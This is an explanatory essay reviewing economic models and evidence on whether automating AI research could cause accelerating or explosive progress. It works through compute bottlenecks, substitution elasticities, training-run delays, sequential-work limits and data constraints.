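Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, built his model to avoid the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one.

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and better AI helps in two ways. Efficiency gains produce more AI labour per chip on tasks AI can already do. Capability gains reduce the share of tasks only people can do. The company has a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips for running AI, and it divides both among the tasks to produce the most research. As in the standard model, improvements become harder to find as AI gets better.

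Amdahl's law roughly shows why gains in both automation and AI speed are necessary. The table shows how much faster a project runs at different levels of each.

| Share of work done by AI | AI 30 times as fast as people | AI 300 times as fast | AI 3,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 23 | 75 | 97 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 231 | 750 |

The speed-up levels off at 10x if only AI speed improves, and at 30x if only the automated share of the work grows. If both increase together, it rises from 7.7x to 75x and then 750x, even though people always do some of the work.

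In Tadepalli's model, capability gains alone can't raise research effort above a fixed limit, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 10,000, its research effort can't exceed the equivalent of 11,000 people, however many tasks AI can do.

Progress keeps accelerating only if two kinds of returns are both above 1:

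- **Efficiency returns**, λη/β, are the number of times AI labour per chip doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
- **Capability returns**, λμ/((1−σ)β), are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Here λ and β mean the same as in the standard model, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A 1% improvement in AI technology raises AI labour per chip by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

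Tadepalli estimated both from recent trends. The number of researchers at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, while the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing could do grew about 2.5-fold. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task up to its METR time horizon and none longer. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, he estimated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. With an elasticity of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, the capability returns are 3.45. Even with an elasticity of 0, they would be about 1.35.

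He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing all six inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence. The results were:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only efficiency too slow | 37% |
| Only capability too slow | 7% |
| Both too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of the simulations. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. He combined four estimates of efficiency progress that range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, so better measurements could change the result completely.

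His capability estimate is less reliable than it appears, because he judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. An expert might need ten minutes to choose the next experiment and a day to fix a software bug, yet AI might learn to fix the bug well before it can choose the experiment. If some short decisions stayed beyond AI however long its time horizon became, the share of work that only humans can do would stop shrinking and the acceleration would eventually end. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it describes only what AI labour could contribute.

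### Feedback through hardware and the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes sectors other than software. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more automated researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

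As an invented example, suppose each round of software improvements provides only 80% of the research effort that the next round requires. With software improvements alone, progress would fade. But if better chips provided another 15% and higher income another 10%, the total would be 105% and growth would accelerate.

Davidson and his co-authors calibrated their main simulation to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Because it fully automates software research, it can't show whether remaining human tasks in software would hold progress back. In a separate analysis, Davidson and his co-authors find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough.

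Like Tadepalli, Davidson and colleagues make the outcome depend on how quickly the human share shrinks, not on whether it reaches zero. But nobody knows whether automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, call this evidence indirect. They add that researchers lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress. The result also depends on chips and the wider economy, so it provides little evidence on whether software alone could produce an explosion within months.

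### Research judgement

Work that requires research judgement, or taste, is the most likely to remain with people. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than agents at much of it, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed mainly because they made poor decisions.

Judgement is hard to train because feedback on it arrives late. Chan and colleagues attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to fast, verifiable feedback. An agent can often find out within hours whether a code change made a small model train faster. But a company may need a year to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and it never learns what the directions it rejected would have produced.

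However, Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Such predictions could help a company choose between existing proposals, but someone still has to come up with good proposals and recognise when none is good enough.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research is software engineering, such as optimising code and testing experiments. If so, the decisions that require rare judgement may be a small share of the work. But in a strictly sequential project, if those decisions took even 5% of the time and could not be sped up, the whole project could run at most 20 times faster.

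Companies could get around this limit by replacing good judgement with more experiments. If a skilled researcher succeeds in one in five experiments and an agent in only one in 20, the agent can match the researcher by running four times as many. How well this works in general depends on the elasticity of substitution. If AI could never do more than 95% of tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort at most 20-fold at an elasticity of 0, but about 2,200-fold at 0.61. The higher figure is plausible only if experiments need little compute. When a single test occupies thousands of chips for weeks, a company can't spare the compute to run four where one would do, so it depends much more on choosing the right experiments.

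AI might also become better than the best people at choosing experiments. If two in five of an AI's experiments succeeded, compared with one in five for a skilled researcher, it would get twice as many useful results from the same chips. Automating judgement could then add much more than the time it saves researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this would count only as an efficiency gain on one task, and he acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

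People will probably hand over these decisions in stages, starting with the settings of an experiment, then the choice of experiments, and only later the research direction. The incentive to automate the remaining work grows as less of it is left. If AI works 30 times as fast as people, automating another 1% of the work makes research about 2% faster when AI already does half of it, and 29% faster when that 1% is all that remains. A company that kept people in charge of research directions for safety reasons would therefore give up more and more speed as other work was automated.

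## Computing power for experiments as a limit

Even if AI systems could do every research task, including choosing the research direction, a company would still need chips to test their ideas, and adding AI researchers wouldn't add chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 useful experiments at a time, and its staff already run that many. A million AI researchers could propose far more experiments, such as changes to the order of training documents, but the company could still run only 100 at once.

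The argument that computing power for experiments will limit progress is probably the strongest gradualist reply to premise 2. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls it the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion, although he is not convinced by it. In his version, a sceptic grants that AI researchers would at first make better use of the chips, but argues that further labour would then add little. The sceptic adds that later ideas take more experiments to find, so progress on a fixed supply of chips would slow down.

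### Labour and chips in one formula

Economists often use this formula for production from two inputs:

F = [αC^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is experiment compute, L is research labour and F is the resulting pace of software progress, and all three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much the pace depends on compute rather than labour at today's levels. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). Extra labour alone can raise the pace to any level if ρ is 0 or more (σ of 1 or more), but only up to a limit if ρ is below 0 (σ below 1).

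If α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and C stays at 1, then with ten times the labour L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is about 0.815, and 0.815^−5 is about 2.8, so the pace nearly triples. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to 0, the average falls to 0.5, and the pace reaches its ceiling of 0.5^−5, or 32. The table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
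|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

For any ρ between −0.4 and 0, ten times the labour raises the pace by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. The value of ρ matters much more at the 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought specifies for ASARA, where the pace rises about 5-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 30-fold if ρ is 0.

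The ceiling also depends on the weight α. Davidson uses 0.5, but Ho and Whitfill put two-thirds of the weight on computing when they estimated OpenAI's research effort. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is below 8 with two-thirds of the weight on computing and 243 with one-third.

The transition could be fast even with a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a 32-fold speedup, and each doubling of software halves the pace that the same research effort achieves. With unlimited labour, software would at first improve 32 times as fast as today, and the pace would return to today's after five doublings. If software doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, those five doublings would take about six months instead of 22. The ceiling would end the acceleration, but people would have had very little time to react by then.

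### Evidence from factories

Much of the early argument relied on values of ρ from other industries. In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI used an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argued that this elasticity would stop a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI reached the tenfold figure, but he calculates that the pace of progress could never exceed about six times today's. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace between about 2 and 100 times today's.

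Davidson doubts that these values apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this is because firms eventually find new ways of producing that make better use of whatever they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work like this in days or weeks.

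These are good reasons not to apply a number from a washing-machine factory to AI research, but they don't show that the ceiling in AI research is high. If nobody has tested the formula beyond a factor of two, it could overestimate the effect of a thousandfold increase as easily as underestimate it. AI researchers might also need experiments to find out which new ways of working are better, and the shortage of chips would slow those experiments too.

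Davidson argues more directly for a high ceiling, drawing on discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled labour. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He and Daniel Eth had assumed 0 in an earlier report, a value he now considers a little too high. These estimates rest on informed judgement rather than measurement, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could insist that the ceiling is low.

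### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from data on AI companies, using OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher if compute can easily replace researchers, but should have hardly changed the mix if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. The paper measures σ as the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

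Whitfill and Wu made the calculation once with plain compute and once with "near-frontier" experiments, which they measure by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models. The second version is based on the idea that larger models need larger experiments.

A hypothetical example shows why the two versions gave opposite results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and training runs become four times as large. An experiment that uses 1% as much computing as a training run now costs twice as much. If a company then spends a larger share of its budget on computing, it is spending more on something that became cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace researchers. But if one counts experiments instead, the same spending went to something that became more expensive, which suggests that the company couldn't do without experiments.

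Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, is 2.58 when they measure compute directly. Their estimate is −0.10 when they instead measure compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is held fixed, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 330 times as fast with a σ of 2.58, but no faster with a σ of 0.

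The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, which is far too few to settle a difference of this size. Whitfill and Wu had reliable wage data only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Their headcounts include staff who don't do research.

The plain-compute estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. When Whitfill and Wu leave out the years before 2020, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When they calculate the price of computing differently, σ falls to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range.

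The near-frontier estimate stays close to or below 0 in all of Whitfill and Wu's checks. This is only limited reassurance, because they had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the estimates, but any change in it over time would. By keeping it constant, they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant too, and they warn that the near-frontier estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

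Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt each version. Their data are weaker for the version that accounts for the size of training runs. But if the version using plain compute were correct, that adjustment should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

Their theoretical results are more useful than either estimate, because they show what follows from each possible σ when the supply of chips is fixed:

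- **If σ is above 1**, progress keeps accelerating after full automation as long as r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, r multiplied by the weight on labour has to be above 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
- **If σ is below 1**, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

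Chan and colleagues conclude from this study that a software-driven intelligence explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They say it is unclear whether experiments will need this much compute.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson's main answer to the near-frontier version is that researchers may not need large experiments, because they can extrapolate from small ones. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed down over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips in that period, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

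Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, an enormous amount of computing by the standards of a few years ago. Josephson thinks experiments of this size are large enough to show which ideas will work at full size. If so, the past decade doesn't support Davidson, because companies could run more of these experiments every year, and their progress doesn't show what would happen once the number stopped growing.

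Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed well-known improvements to language models and classified them by whether they help at small sizes. They also tested several on a model with 165 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about a tenth the size of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the computing power needed for the same results by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, whose benefit depends on large amounts of computing power, reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large sizes. Josephson estimates that improvements like the transformer account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

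One of his examples is multi-query attention, a technique that reduces how much memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mostly on small models, for which memory was not a constraint, so its value became clear only when models grew. A company that relied on small experiments might have dropped it. But the team tested its improvements at only one model size and measured only how well models predict text. It didn't study further training, where companies often run many experiments on smaller models.

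In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho adds that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

However, some experiments that Ho describes suggest that small tests can reveal more than Josephson allows. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient when it used 30 times as many. A modern AI chip can do the larger number of calculations in a few minutes. Anyone who compared the two designs at both sizes would have seen the transformer's advantage growing quickly, even though its full value appears only in models trained with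 millions of times more computing.

This is a favourable case for small experiments, since Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won and used a version that others had spent years improving. It still shows that researchers don't always need large amounts of compute to discover an idea whose benefits depend on it. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

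In Whitfill and Wu's model, if experiments at a thousandth of full size are as informative as full-sized ones, a company can run 1,000 times as many. But this multiplies the number of experiments only once. If AI researchers are no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, the multiplier stays the same and the ceiling remains. To keep raising the ceiling, they would have to learn from smaller and smaller fractions of a full training run.

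### Gains that come from scale itself

Ho raises a separate problem that good extrapolation can't solve. Some of what researchers measure as software progress may come from using a few old ideas with more and more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to a training run of 10^23 calculations and estimated that modern transformers would be more than 20,000 times as efficient as LSTMs. Most of this gain came from the original switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger training runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips would stop getting these automatic gains, so estimates of r from past progress would be too high.

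Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already noted that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas. The similarity is weak evidence for this explanation, since growing investment in AI could have sped up both. Gundlach and colleagues provide a more specific mechanism, but their experiments stopped at about 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure requires what Ho calls a heroic extrapolation over another five orders of magnitude.

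Ho also gives a reason to raise estimates of r. Some estimates assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but his best guess is ten times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Using ten instead of three would roughly double r. He thinks much of this progress comes from better data, which may depend less on scale, and that AI researchers might cause an explosion just by building better training environments. Overall, though, he finds an explosion less likely than he did before he looked into the question.

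### Making experiments cheaper

Davidson's second reply is that software progress would increase the number of experiments as well as the amount of research labour. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

Efficiency gains allow more experiments only if the experiments can stay at the same level of ability. Suppose a company's largest training run uses 50,000 chips, and a useful experiment uses 500 chips for the same length of time. After efficiency doubles, the company could repeat the old experiment with 250 chips. But if it uses all 50,000 chips to train a more capable model, an experiment at 1% of full size still needs 500. Whitfill and Wu point out that efficiency gains cancel out in this case, because the gains reduce the computing power needed for training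 and research by the same proportion.

A company could avoid the problem for a while by making models at one level of ability more efficient, rather than making them more capable. It could then run more and more AI researchers and experiments on the same chips. When progress slowed, it could use what it had learned to train a much more capable model. Outsiders who tracked only the ability of the company's best model would see very little of this progress until then.

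Reducing the computing power each experiment needs might not be enough for lasting acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that r is about 0.83 for computer chess. The estimate measures research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, rather than by the number of researchers. If AI research had the same returns, progress would gradually fade even if every efficiency gain proportionally reduced the computing power needed per experiment. The standard error is 0.15, though, so the true value could be above 1.

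### Choosing better experiments

Davidson's third reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They could have better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. If that is roughly right, research skill can replace a lot of computing power.

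Eight guesses are weak evidence, and choosing experiments better can only help so much on its own. If one in five of a company's experiments now succeeds, choosing perfectly would give it at most five times as many successes. To gain more, AI researchers would have to find ideas that are worth more when they succeed, or learn more from each failure. They might well do both, but nobody has measured how much they could gain this way.

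Davidson also argues that AI can improve in several ways, so a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it held back all of them. Automated researchers could improve the tools and instructions around existing models, or have models produce better training data. A company would shift its effort towards whichever approach made the best use of plentiful labour.

DeepSeek's experience gives some support to both sides. Josephson reports that the Chinese company, which had limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek evidently made progress despite a shortage of chips. But Josephson says its most valuable improvements work best in large models, so its success doesn't show that a company could make progress without large experiments.

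Although Davidson and Ho emphasise opposite sides of the argument, their forecasts overlap. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software progress could match a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware. Ho puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%. Both think limited compute could prevent an explosion of this size, but neither thinks it would prevent progress from speeding up.

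### AI researchers need chips too

Davidson, Whitfill and Wu hold experiment compute fixed when they calculate the effect of adding AI researchers, as if running those researchers took no chips away from experiments. In practice, a company that wants to run more AI researchers has to take chips from its experiments, its customers or its training runs.

Suppose a company could get 1,000 times its current research labour by using all its experiment chips to run AI researchers. The table shows the pace of progress for different splits of the chips between AI researchers and experiments, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.2.

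| Share of chips running AI researchers | Research labour | Experiment compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 101 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 251 | 0.75 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 501 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 901 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The best choice is to use about a quarter of the chips to run AI researchers, which makes progress about six times as fast. If the extra labour needed no chips, a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress ten times as fast. Using most of the chips to run AI researchers would lose nearly all the benefit, because very little computing power would be left for testing their ideas.

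AI researchers compete less with experiments for chips as they need less computing power to run. If the company could get ten times as much labour from each chip, it would do best to give AI researchers slightly less than a fifth of its chips, and progress would be about ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues' estimate of the possible AI workforce also suggests that AI labour could come to need very little computing power. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, while an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a day. OpenAI could therefore match the work of about 20 million researchers, or of a million with a twentieth of its capacity. But AI systems that think for longer before each decision would use many more tokens, and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

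Larger experiments justify more AI analysis. Suppose $50,000 of additional analysis raises an experiment's chance of success from 20% to 25%. If the experiment costs $1 million, the average cost of a success falls from $5 million to $4.2 million. If it costs $10,000, the average cost of a success rises from $50,000 to $240,000, and the company would do better to spend the money on more experiments. AI labour is therefore most useful as a replacement for compute when experiments are large, which is also when the shortage of compute is worst.

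### Testing whether small results carry over

The disagreement depends most on whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they do, and AI researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments, a fixed supply of chips would allow a long acceleration. If useful experiments must use a fixed fraction of the computing power of the largest training run, limited computing power could stop the acceleration early.

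AI companies are in the best position to find out whether AI systems can learn more from small experiments than people can, since these companies test promising ideas on models of several sizes before a main training run. For each idea, a company could compare the gain predicted from the small tests with the actual gain in the large model, and check whether AI systems predict this gain more accurately than people. It could also check whether the smallest useful test needs a smaller fraction of the main run's computing power over time.

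Experiments on researchers would also help. Ho suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. For example, a company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and AI labour, then compare how much each team improves the same model.

Companies rarely run large tests of ideas that did badly in small ones. Existing records can therefore show how often a promising idea fails in a large model, but not how often a company has rejected an idea like multi-query attention that would have succeeded. To measure that, a company would have to test a random sample of rejected ideas at full size, even though it expected most of them to fail.

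## Training time, sequential work and data as limits

A company with plenty of chips for experiments would still face delays. Its main training runs take months, many experiments can't start until others have finished, some skills require data that nobody has collected, and new chip designs take years to reach a data centre. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold back progress, so the arguments rely mostly on simple models. Each of these limits could prevent progress from accelerating, cap its pace, or only delay it.

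### Training runs

A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every new model needed a three-month run, a company that did one run at a time could produce at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had. Progress could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before. But the wait for each training run would slow progress, much as the wait for delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in the Chicago pile.

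One way around this is to keep improving the same model after its main training run, with further training, better instructions or better tools. Eth and Davidson of Forethought cite an analysis which found that one such improvement often helped as much in a particular field as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. A large gain in the model's ability at AI research alone would be enough to keep the feedback loop going. But an improvement that helps a model solve mathematics problems may not help it choose experiments, and nobody knows how many such improvements one model can benefit from. Further training is also taking longer and becoming more important, so it could become a bottleneck itself.

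The company could also make training more efficient and use part of the gain to finish sooner. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company can then train in a third of the time, about 20 days, and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. This is attractive when progress is fast, because a model that takes months to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

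Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of software progress. Under its median assumptions, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If a company also has to retrain its models, it needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme scenario where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining makes acceleration take twice as long.

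The delay is much larger if automation arrives suddenly. Forethought also modelled a company that has just automated its research and is making software progress about ten times as fast as today, but still has long training runs. The table shows how many months it takes for software to become infinitely good in the model. In reality, software would reach some other limit instead.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
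|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training time slows progress most in the most abrupt scenarios, where a company automates its research unexpectedly and has no time to shorten its training runs. If automation is gradual, the company can shorten them as progress speeds up. Forethought describes these calculations as a rough research note and has less confidence in them than in its other work.

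There seems to be plenty of room to make training more efficient. Reducing a 100-day run to one day would take a 100-fold gain in efficiency, or two of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Forethought thinks are available. This assumes that a shorter run can still keep all the chips busy at once. Other steps add delay too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole interval between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. If training takes 90 days and evaluation takes 30, cutting training to three days makes the whole cycle only 3.6 times as fast.

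Training time would therefore delay acceleration rather than prevent it. But if companies could not shorten training below some minimum, that minimum would cap the number of model generations per year.

### Work that has to happen in order

The standard growth model assumes that a company can make progress at any speed by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. He also argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

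In his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell adds a ceiling to the growth model. If R is the research effort available and P is the most effort that current tools and methods can usefully divide up and recombine, the effective research effort is the smaller of the two:

E = min(R, P)

Suppose a company's AI systems can do the work of a million researchers, but its tools can coordinate only 50,000. Adding another million AI researchers would not help, but the company would double its effective effort if its tools could coordinate 100,000. Trammell calls anything that raises this limit "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's work on teams of agents as an example.

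What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. The table gives an example with invented figures, in which each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers but takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous doubling, and the ceiling is the tighter limit throughout.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Months each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
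| 70% | 2, 1.8, 1.6 | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 50% | 2, 2, 2 | Progress is steady |

Progress would fade if the rise were less than 50%. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a lasting acceleration in this model. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past data also provide little evidence about the ceiling.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. However, copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested made similar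 mistakes even on different questions, which is some evidence that shared biases are a problem in practice. Developers could try to train more varied systems.

Better coordination can't remove the waiting when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project alternates between half-day decisions and one-day experiments, with 50 of each, and every step depends on the one before. The project takes 75 days. A million copies of the researcher might make better decisions, but if they follow the same steps, they still need 75 days. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast needs about 51, because the decisions now take less than a day in total. Finishing much sooner would require faster chips, shorter experiments or a plan with fewer steps.

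A company could avoid some of the waiting by running every possible next experiment at once. If there are ten options at each of three steps, testing one step at a time takes 30 experiments, while testing every combination takes 1,000. With six steps, testing one step at a time takes 60 experiments, and testing every combination takes a million. A company short of experiment compute could therefore do this only for very short sequences. Good judgement helps much more, because it can rule out most options in advance and perhaps reduce the number of steps.

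Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. He mainly objects to forecasts of its timing, because they leave out how quickly the ceiling would rise. Depending on that rate, sequential work could delay the acceleration, cap the pace or have little effect. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that.

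### Data with quick checks and data with slow ones

Models have learned mostly from human writing and from demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by training models on their own attempts, which programs can check quickly. Much of AI research allows similarly quick checks. Checks in biology are often slower because cells have to grow and patients have to respond to treatment. AI could therefore become far better than people at AI research while still improving slowly at medicine.

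*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, concludes from theoretical work that open-ended self-improvement requires continued outside input, such as data, computing power or an environment to act in, unless systems gain something that current designs lack. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could become superhuman just by studying its own writing, but a weaker reason to doubt that automated AI research could sustain self-improvement, because every experiment provides new information from outside the model.

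In an essay on data limits, Forethought argues that a software-driven explosion wouldn't need ever more data, since software progress partly consists of learning the same things from less. One problem it does expect is improving the quality of the data. Companies now do this by paying experts, but no expert can supply examples of work beyond human ability. AI systems would have to construct better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

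AI would also know little about its own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer partly because they have read millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. There might be only a few AI-written papers about a method invented last week. Automated researchers could match people on familiar methods but fall behind them on new ones until developers produced more practice material or found ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

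Forethought thinks both problems would slow each stage by a similar proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made both stages take 50% longer, they would last six months and one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

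This conclusion depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If data problems made the first stage take 50% longer but the second take six times as long, both would last six months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if each new method was harder to learn from a few examples than the one before. A reader of the essay suggested that a meaningful explosion might be impossible until AI learns roughly as efficiently as people do, because judgement about research has to keep up with new methods.

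Forethought is less confident about the period before full automation. There is a lot of data on coding but much less on good research judgement. If skills learned in one kind of task don't transfer well to others, companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. A shortage of data could then significantly delay the start of the feedback loop, even if it did little to slow the loop afterwards.

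### The cost of training environments

Such practice tasks are called training environments. Each one needs a problem, software the model can use to work on it, and a reliable way to judge the result. A leading company can afford to hire experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. At that rate, 100 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $30 million, less than 1% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

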